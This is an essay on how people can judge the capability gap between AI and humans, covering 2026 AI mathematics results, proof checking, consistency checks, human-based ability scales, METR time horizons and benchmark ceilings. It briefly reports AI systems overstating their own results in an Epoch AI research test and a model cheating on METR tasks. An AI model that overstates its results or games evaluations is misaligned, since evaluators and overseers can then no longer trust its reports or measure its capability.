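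AI mathematics in 2026 offers a good test of how much a judge can learn this way. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false, a result he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* uses his announcement as its title.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps are reversible in the neighbourhood of every point, meaning that points close together never end up in the same place. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole. Alpöge's counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and turns them into these three:

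- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

| x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4, 0, 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4, 0, 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4, 0, 0 |

Three different starting points lead to the same result, so the map can't be reversed. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check that the results match. For the second row, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. To show that the map is reversible near every point, a judge has to calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant and find that it is the same non-zero number everywhere, in this case −2. This takes some calculus, but a student could do it in an afternoon.

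The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the example the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He called the verification "extremely quick" but the formulas "a massive miracle". In general, a determinant built from formulas of this size could have about 1,300 terms that vary with x, y and z, and here they all cancel out. Three general formulas of this size have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total, 120 each. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find such an example by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently confirmed the counterexample with another proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

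A judge who asked an AI model instead of doing the calculation could have got the wrong answer. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports an exchange with Claude within a day or two of the announcement. Asked whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

### A proof about every possible method

The proof of VP ≠ VNP is harder to check because it shows that something doesn't exist. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the permanent and the determinant. For both, you choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen numbers together, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. For a table with rows 1, 2, 3; 4,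 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. Shortcuts reduce the work for the determinant to a few thousand multiplications, but the best known method for the permanent takes roughly twice as long with each extra row. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could calculate the permanent of a table with n rows in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of n.

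On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof, and OpenAI released another within hours. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof shows that at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps are needed, for some constant c, and that OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. If c is 1, Anthropic's expression equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). That power is 2 for a table of about 3,000 rows and 3 for one of about 500 billion, so it grows extremely slowly, but it eventually passes any fixed number. The true number of steps needed could still be far higher. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (Naru News, 2026) explains that the result doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do more with a number than add and multiply it.

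A single counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, but no example could prove that every method fails, so a judge of that claim has to check the whole argument. The table shows how long a person would take to read the formal versions of three AI proofs at five seconds a line, working 40 hours a week. The sizes of the first two proofs come from *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026), and the size of the third comes from *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

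| Proof | Lines of Lean | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic | 73,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI | 440,000 | 15 weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million | 12 years |

Nobody has to read the VP ≠ VNP proofs to check them, because the proof-checking software Lean can do it. Aaronson says that Lean certifies them to a standard well beyond what mathematicians normally expect of a published paper, although he understood only a little of the proofs when he wrote.

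As 凤凰网 points out, Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. If someone accidentally wrote a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 10 and less than 5, Lean would accept any conclusion about them, because there are no such numbers. People therefore still have to read the theorem and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. One of OpenAI's results from October 2026 restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. The paper is 199 pages long, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

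Automatic checks can fail for other reasons. Epoch AI removed two problems from a set of open problems because it found that its checking programs wouldn't reliably recognise a correct solution. A judge relying on such a checker might conclude that a machine had failed when it had succeeded.

### What a count of solved problems measures

One might try to measure the capability gap by counting the results that can be checked. In a LessWrong post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with a lot of help from it. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI's success isn't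 limited to finding counterexamples.

Thirty-two problems in half a year is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the four that people resolved in the year used for comparison. That doesn't mean AI is 16 times as good as human mathematicians. The ratio isn't even a stable measure of output, because it depends on the comparison year. People resolved fewer than 32 of these problems from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year, so using the average year would give a ratio of around 70.

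Part of the difference is the amount of work. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars", and The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Even if every agent had been no better than a human mathematician, people could hardly have matched the effort. Mathematicians also divide their attention among thousands of problems, and a problem may stay open partly because few people have worked on it seriously.

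OpenAI's results of 6 October were much cheaper. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each took three hours of computing and cost between $100 and $1,000, so extra computing doesn't explain everything. But the choice of problems also matters. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 (9 per cent). It described 63 per cent of those as fully solved, which would be about 6 per cent of the original list. In an earlier announcement the success rate had been 45 per cent. At first, only 42 per cent of the October results had a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal theorems matched the original problems.

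A burst of solutions doesn't require a large lead in ability either. Many well-known open problems may be only just beyond human ability. A mind slightly better than the best mathematicians could solve a backlog of these in a few months and then slow down, and a mind with an enormous lead might start the same way. At a rate of 64 a year, the remaining 68 of the 100 problems would be solved in about 13 months, so the count will soon have a ceiling effect and won't distinguish between minds that can solve everything on the list.

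Judges can control some of this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Epoch AI does so in FrontierMath Erdős, which gives each AI system the same 68 problems and by default spends no more than $300 on each. It requires formal proofs, so a system that found the right idea but couldn't formalise it would fail. A comparison with people would also need a budget for the people, and $300 wouldn't buy much of a mathematician's time.

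### A research test that AI failed

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a method of training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, as one in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The tested models had never seen this method, but they could run experiments and used computing time worth thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent, according to the full report on the test, also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026). Both models overstated their results.

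Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find the Jacobian counterexample three months earlier. The model had gone beyond what mathematicians had achieved on a famous problem and then fallen far short of researchers in another field, so no single ratio could describe how its ability compared with people's.

But the test may make people look better than they are, because Epoch AI compared the models with a human method that had worked well enough to publish. A typical researcher given the same time and money might also have fallen far short of it. Epoch AI also used only one method, and the models might have done better or worse against another. The percentages don't show how much better one model is than the other, for the same reasons that benchmark scores don't.

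Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully match the human method. That method was already in their training data, so the test could no longer show whether they would have invented it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities AI needs for this kind of research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems). The October scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

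The two fields also differ in how easily a judge can catch a false claim. Lean will reject a model's proof of a theorem if the proof has a gap. But to check whether a model has found a better training method, someone has to rerun the experiments, make sure the comparison was fair and see whether the gain appears on other tasks.

### Checking without understanding

A judge can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, explains that mathematicians usually gain their understanding by working through examples and guessing at smaller results that turn out to be wrong. Someone can now skip all that by giving an open problem to an AI model and waiting an hour or two. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a quotation from the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and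 understanding" rather than theorems by themselves.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, authors may use AI, but each may submit no more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must come with a video in which an author explains the work. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

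The committee is worried about how well people understand AI's work, so even a perfect proof checker wouldn't solve its problem. The video is an imperfect test of that understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI, but it would at least catch someone who had only copied out a proof.

The time people take to understand a machine's result may reveal more about the gap in intelligence than the time they take to check it. People understood much of the Jacobian counterexample almost at once. In Tao's account, the map comes from multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear expression, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three starting points lead to the same result. But Tao had no completely satisfactory explanation for one step of the construction.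 Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explained which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them.

In other cases people went further than the machine. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Aaronson reports that a group of researchers used AI to find a faster algorithm for connecting the points of a network with the least total length. They credited the AI with the main ideas, then simplified and clarified the argument themselves. After the October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he was stunned to find that one of his favourite tricks had helped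 to solve two very different problems.

These cases suggest that, for at least some results, people could catch up with the machine fairly quickly once they had seen the answer. These are probably the easier cases, because people pay most attention to results they can follow, and nobody could absorb 17.4 million lines of Lean in a few weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 of the October results could use them to do many new things. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls, though he stresses that this isn't a prediction.

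### When there is no certificate

Many of the questions people would ask a smarter machine have answers they could not check directly. Nobody can check today whether a forecast for 2040 is right, and no proof checker can determine whether a judge should grant bail. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed looking for contradictions in the machine's answers instead. A person may not know the right answer to either of two questions but still know how the answers should be related.

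In chess, for example, a position and its mirror image are equally good for White if neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues found that a chess program far stronger than any human sometimes gave such equivalent positions opposite assessments. At least one assessment must have been wrong, and a person could know this without knowing which. They also found that GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse over time, which is impossible because a record changes only when someone beats it. In one legal example, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

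Paleka and other colleagues extended the idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), and measured contradictions by how much money someone could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election. By its forecasts, a ticket that pays a dollar if the first candidate wins is worth 60 cents, and so is a similar ticket on the second. Someone who sold it both tickets at those prices would collect $1.20, pay out at most a dollar, and make at least 20 cents whoever won. The true chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of the forecasts must be too high by ten percentage points or more.

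A contradiction therefore puts an upper bound on a machine's accuracy on those questions, even if the judge knows nothing about the candidates. It doesn't put an upper bound on the machine's overall ability. The chess program that contradicted itself could still beat any human, just as KataGo could beat professionals who didn't know its weakness.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence, because even a forecaster that gives every event a 50 per cent chance will never contradict itself about whether something will or won't happen. Still, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the results were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign for forecasters like the ones they tested, but nobody can yet confirm that the link would hold for a forecaster much better than people. A model trained to pass the checks might also learn to avoid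 contradictions without learning anything more about the world.

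## Human performance as the unit of measurement

Consistency checks can expose a machine's mistakes, but they don't show how much smarter than people it is. People often describe an unfamiliar size by comparing it with a familiar one, and the differences in mental ability they know best are those between people. Someone might say that a machine is as far above the best physicist as the best physicist is above a typical one. This comparison is informative only if the gap between the two physicists is a fixed amount and the same unit still makes sense above the best human.

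### The village idiot and Einstein

In talks about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky used to draw intelligence as a line, with the mouse and the chimpanzee first, the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further on, and the line continuing far beyond them. He wanted to correct what he considered a parochial picture, in which people tend to put the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. If he is right, an AI system that reaches the village idiot's level may pass Einstein soon afterwards, and the human range covers only a very small part of the scale.

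The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be far to the right on the line. Neither he nor Yudkowsky could show that the other was wrong, because the line had an order but no stated scale. One reader of Yudkowsky's account asked whether Einstein was 20 per cent, three times or ten times smarter than him, and pointed out that each answer would be correct on some scale.

Another reader distinguished two things the line might measure. The first is the effort it takes to design a mind. Evolution took millions of years to produce the differences between chimpanzees and humans, and the genetic differences among people are tiny by comparison, so all humans belong close together on this scale. The second is what a mind can accomplish, such as solving problems or inventing technology. On that scale, it is much less obvious that Einstein belongs next to the village idiot.

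Yudkowsky granted that these were different scales but thought they would agree more than his critics expected. He replied that anyone can make the gap between the two men look enormous by counting how many times each has invented general relativity, and asked whether a chimpanzee's scale would favour Einstein so heavily. It probably wouldn't, since both men could talk, cook and plan a journey. But a chimpanzee has no use for physics, so its scale would also leave out the differences that matter most to someone judging a machine that does research.

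### How wide the human range is

Critics of Yudkowsky's line point to fields such as mathematics and programming, where a typical practitioner seems much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. They add that draughts, chess and Go programs took years or decades to get from the level of a weak human player to that of the champion, which is surprising if the human range is so narrow. But the time this took also depends on how fast developers were improving the programs.

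Some of the critics' examples are circular. The median person can't solve a famous open problem in physics, but almost no one else can either. A task at the very top of human ability will separate the best people from the rest even if the range of ability is narrow.

An experiment from the 1960s looks more promising because people and other animals did the same task. They had to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects.

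| Group | Trials needed | Multiple of the best humans' trials |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 | 10.7 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 | 9.5 |
| Children aged four to six | 760 | 5.5 |
| Best humans | 138 | 1 |

The children needed 622 more trials than the best humans and 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the two differences are nearly equal. But the gap among humans is much larger as a ratio, since the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the monkeys needed only 1.9 times as many as the children.

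The figures are also weak evidence about how adults differ in intelligence. The slower human group were young children, so age, schooling and a better understanding of what the experimenter wants could explain much of the difference. The figures come from one task in one study, and the chimpanzees hardly beat the monkeys at it, which suggests that the task misses much of what people mean by intelligence.

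Other evidence points to a narrow range of human ability. In the 1930s the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on abilities with natural units, including running, and found that the best person in a thousand often did only two or three times as well as the worst. Such differences in ability could still produce huge differences in achievement. Suppose that success in research depends on five abilities that multiply together, and that the best person has 2.5 times as much of each as the worst. The best person will then achieve 2.5⁵, or about 98, times as much. Whether the human range looks narrow or wide therefore depends on whether one measures abilities or results.

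The range of human performance can also change. A thousand years ago the median person couldn't read or do written arithmetic, and schools have since greatly improved the typical adult's abilities without changing anyone's genes.

### Twice the distance from typical to best

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses part of this range as a unit. It defines an artificial superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher similarly, using the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company.

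This is more precise than "vastly better". When a judge divides one gap by another, the scale's unit and zero cancel out. The judge still needs an interval scale, and different scales can give very different thresholds. Suppose a typical researcher makes one important discovery in a decade and the best researcher makes ten. Counted in discoveries, the best researcher leads by nine, so a superintelligence would have to lead by another 18 and make 28. Counted in multiples, the best researcher leads by a factor of ten, and doubling that gap means multiplying by ten twice, so the superintelligence would have to make 1,000.

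Chess does have an agreed scale. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500, Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is a lead of 382 points, and a chess superintelligence needs a rating of 3,646. The best programs are rated about 3,600, so they would be close to the threshold if their ratings and human ratings had the same zero point. But many people earn a living from chess without being grandmasters. If the median professional is rated 2,300, the threshold rises to 4,046, because each point taken off the median adds two to the threshold. Strong players draw so often that even a perfect player might never be rated that high.

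On tests with a maximum score, the definition can require an impossible result. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* includes human results on a set of hard mathematics problems, on which a computer science PhD student scored 40 per cent and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. If the student counts as typical and the medallist as the best, a superintelligence would have to beat the medallist by twice the 50-point gap between them, for a score of 190 per cent. When the best adult is no better than the typical one, as in counting coffee mugs, the gap is zero and a machine would only have to equal people. The definition roughly indicates what its makers have in mind, but it doesn't set a consistent distance between human and superintelligent performance.

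### Counting the people who could do it

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a ruler that needs no typical professional. They define the level of a task by the share of the world's population that could do it:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed, and the base B is how many times rarer success becomes with each extra level. The table uses B = 10 and a population of eight billion.

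| People who could do the task | Share of the population | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0 |
| 800 million | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 1 in a million | 6 |
| One person | 1 in 8 billion | 9.9 |
| Nobody | 0 | none |

The human population can define levels only up to 9.9. For a task that nobody can do, p is zero, and the formula gives no finite level. The scale therefore can't distinguish a task slightly beyond the best living person from one that would take people another thousand years of progress. Counting everybody who has ever lived, perhaps 117 billion people, would add only 1.2 levels.

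Romero and colleagues compare their scale to a unit of length based on the average human foot, which can also measure other objects. This unit can measure a wall much longer than any human foot because a builder can lay it end to end along the wall, but nobody knows how to add up levels of reasoning in the same way.

Within the human range, the levels measure how rare an ability is, not how much intelligence it takes. A task that required fluent Finnish would be at about level 3.2, since roughly five and a half million people speak the language, but small children in Finland could do it. A machine that could do every task at level 6 might be better than any single person, because a different 8,000 people might succeed at each task.

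No one has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated the shares. They took questions with known success rates from school and reasoning tests. They then described the test-takers and the world's population to a language model, and asked it to estimate how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly. To check this method, they gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to estimate the success rate of all test-takers.

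On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the estimates were wrong by three or four percentage points on average. Assuming that the whole group would do as well as the subgroup gave an error of about seven points, so the models helped. On TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for schoolchildren in many countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The estimates' correlation with the true success rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. That is discouraging, because estimating the abilities of the whole world also means extrapolating across countries and school systems.

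An error of three percentage points in the estimated share of people who would succeed matters more for rare abilities. It changes the level by only 0.03 if half of all people would succeed, but by 0.6 if 1 per cent would succeed and the estimate is 4 per cent.

Romero and colleagues also found that one base doesn't suit every ability. A language model graded each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of mental demand, using written descriptions of each. Success became about 32 times rarer with each grade of "volume", the amount of material in a question, but only about five times rarer with each grade of knowledge, and hardly rarer at all with each grade of comprehension. With a base of 32, only one living person could do a task at level 6.6, while with a base of five, that point is at about level 14. A machine at level 8 on two abilities could therefore be within the human range on one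 and beyond everybody on the other.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

A time horizon uses how long a task takes people, instead of how many of them can do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the usual version, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with 50 per cent probability. METR times skilled professionals on each task and averages their successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits this curve to the results:

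chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need, h is the model's time horizon, and α is the steepness of the curve. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

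| Model | Time horizon | Gain over the model above | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 156 minutes | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 minutes | 7.5 |

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis objects that reading the second column as a ratio scale of capability leads to absurd conclusions, even though minutes have a true zero. The next version of Claude after Opus 4.5 rose from 293 to 719 minutes. That gain of 426 minutes would exceed all earlier progress combined, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this objection may be unfair, since the estimates are uncertain at the top of the range. For tasks that the models complete 80 per cent of the time, the same step is only about 40 per cent as large as everything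 before it, though that still seems far too much for one upgrade.

Counting doublings gives a more believable picture, with 1.3 between the two versions and 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests this is because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He might spend weeks with textbooks on an exam question that a mathematics PhD student answers quickly, but few people would conclude that the student was hundreds of times better at mathematics. But employers pay for time, so someone interested in the economic value of AI could reasonably prefer hours to doublings.

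Each doubling of human time doesn't add the same amount of difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for AI, instead of assuming that every doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty barely rose from two-minute to 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

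The unit also depends on which humans METR times. They are mostly graduates of leading universities, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each task. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as such newcomers at tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. If METR had timed its engineers instead, a ten-hour horizon on those tasks would have been about one hour for the same model.

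### Where the hours run out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Evaluators need tasks that a model usually fails to find the length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, and they were running out of such tasks. Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since a model with a true success rate of 55 per cent would pass all five about one time in 20.

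When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that few were too hard for the latest models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. METR also based this judgment on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

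Later that month METR reported an even less certain result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Longer tasks would raise the limit, but people have to do them first. At METR's rate of one doubling every four months, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months. Timing four people on each of 20 year-long tasks would take 80 years of work. Evaluators can't avoid this by combining short tasks, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Tasks that no person can finish have no human completion time to measure.

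Kinniment and colleagues tried to extend the range in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added more open-ended tasks and tasks they estimate would take people far longer. The models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at those that needed judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

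The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate where METR's chart would have stood in September. At 80 per cent reliability, he got a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from work inside the company, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes. Part of the difference is that the best models weren't all OpenAI's, but the ratio was still 33 when he compared the same models. Critics replied that some of the tasks inside the company may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a horizon in hours means little without a description of the tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met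 the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from its own work.

### Putting people on the AI index

A judge can treat people as test-takers and place them on the machines' scale, instead of measuring machines in human units. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this with the framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the older version of the scale, average people scored 0.55, educated people from other fields 1.54, experts in the field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81, just above the experts.

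This ranking appeared only after General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above experts. Test-makers had given common-sense questions, which were hard for AI, mainly to ordinary people, and difficult science questions mainly to experts. The formula therefore gave ordinary people credit for beating machines at questions that experts had never taken. The lab also had only two to four scores for most human groups, and one visual test relied on three volunteers. If the experts' 2.54 stands for the median professional, the AI Futures Project's definition puts superintelligence at 8.51 on this scale, but the top performers' score used in that calculation comes from only two test results.

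In September 2026 the lab published a version with four separate abilities:

expected score = g + (1 − g)σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)

Each test-taker has four abilities, C₁ to C₄, and each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from random guessing, such as 25 per cent when each question has four options. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

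The lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Repeated runs of the calculation at first gave different estimates of ability, so the lab also assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. These assumptions are sensible, but they partly determine the order of the human groups. The table shows where the best models stood at the end of August.

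| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Working through long tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with educated non-experts |
| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no recent model had taken them |

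The lab attributes much of the models' lead in science to breadth of recall. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, people with or studying for PhDs in other fields scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Experts in the right field scored 81 per cent and the best model about 95. By this measure, every model since 2023 has been ahead of all the human groups, but it is hard to believe that every one has been better at research.

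Only six of the lab's ten runs gave the results in the table. The other four fit the scores equally well but placed people much lower on long tasks, so the best models were about to pass every human group. They also placed people higher on abstract reasoning, where the best models came out below the average person. The same data therefore supported opposite answers about how the best models compare with people.

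### ARC-AGI and the human ceiling

In the ARC-AGI-2 test, test-takers work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's model o3. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a score of 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests.

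Astra's score is hard to reconcile with the runs in which the best models did worse than the average person. The lab's main forecast, that models would reach the experts' level in abstract reasoning by spring 2027, also looks too late for this kind of puzzle. But the score doesn't show that Astra has passed the experts, who would also score close to 100 per cent, and the puzzles don't cover everything that might count as abstract reasoning.

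ARC-AGI-3 was designed to be harder for machines. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, Astra scored 100 per cent.

That run used software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard software, Astra scored 70.3 per cent, less than the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The adapted software thus raised Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models. A judge who saw only the standard result would have underestimated what Astra could do with better tools.

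Any test that treats human performance as the maximum also has a ceiling effect, because it can't measure how far a system exceeds that level. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system needs with the number that people needed. A system that matches the human standard throughout gets full marks, and it can't raise its score by needing half or a tenth as many actions. The test was too hard in March to distinguish the leading models from one another, but by November it had become too easy to show how far the best of them could surpass people.

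Even if test-makers removed the cap and reported how many times as efficient as people a system is, the length of each level's shortest solution would still limit the score. If people need 40 actions to finish a level and the shortest solution takes 25, no system can be more than 1.6 times as efficient as people, however much smarter it is.

### Who can write a hard enough question

Harder tests would raise the ceiling, provided someone can write them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this is becoming a serious constraint. In their model, the amount a question reveals about the best systems is

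φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, and z, from 0 to 1, is how far developers or their models have seen the question or prepared for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty and capability are equal. Questions far below the best systems reveal little because all of them succeed, and questions far above reveal little because all of them fail.

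Under the S-shaped curve used for the capabilities index, a question is most informative about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. It takes about 13 questions that the model answers correctly 98 per cent of the time to provide as much information as one such question. A test-maker could in principle make up for easy questions by using more of them, but only if the few answers marked wrong reflect the model's limits rather than typing errors in the answer key.

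As models improve, the useful test questions are those near the limit of what people know, and few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing questions rises faster and faster with difficulty, which is plausible, but they did not measure this across many benchmarks. They also argue that companies will spend too little on good tests because much of the benefit goes to others. Benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its introduction.

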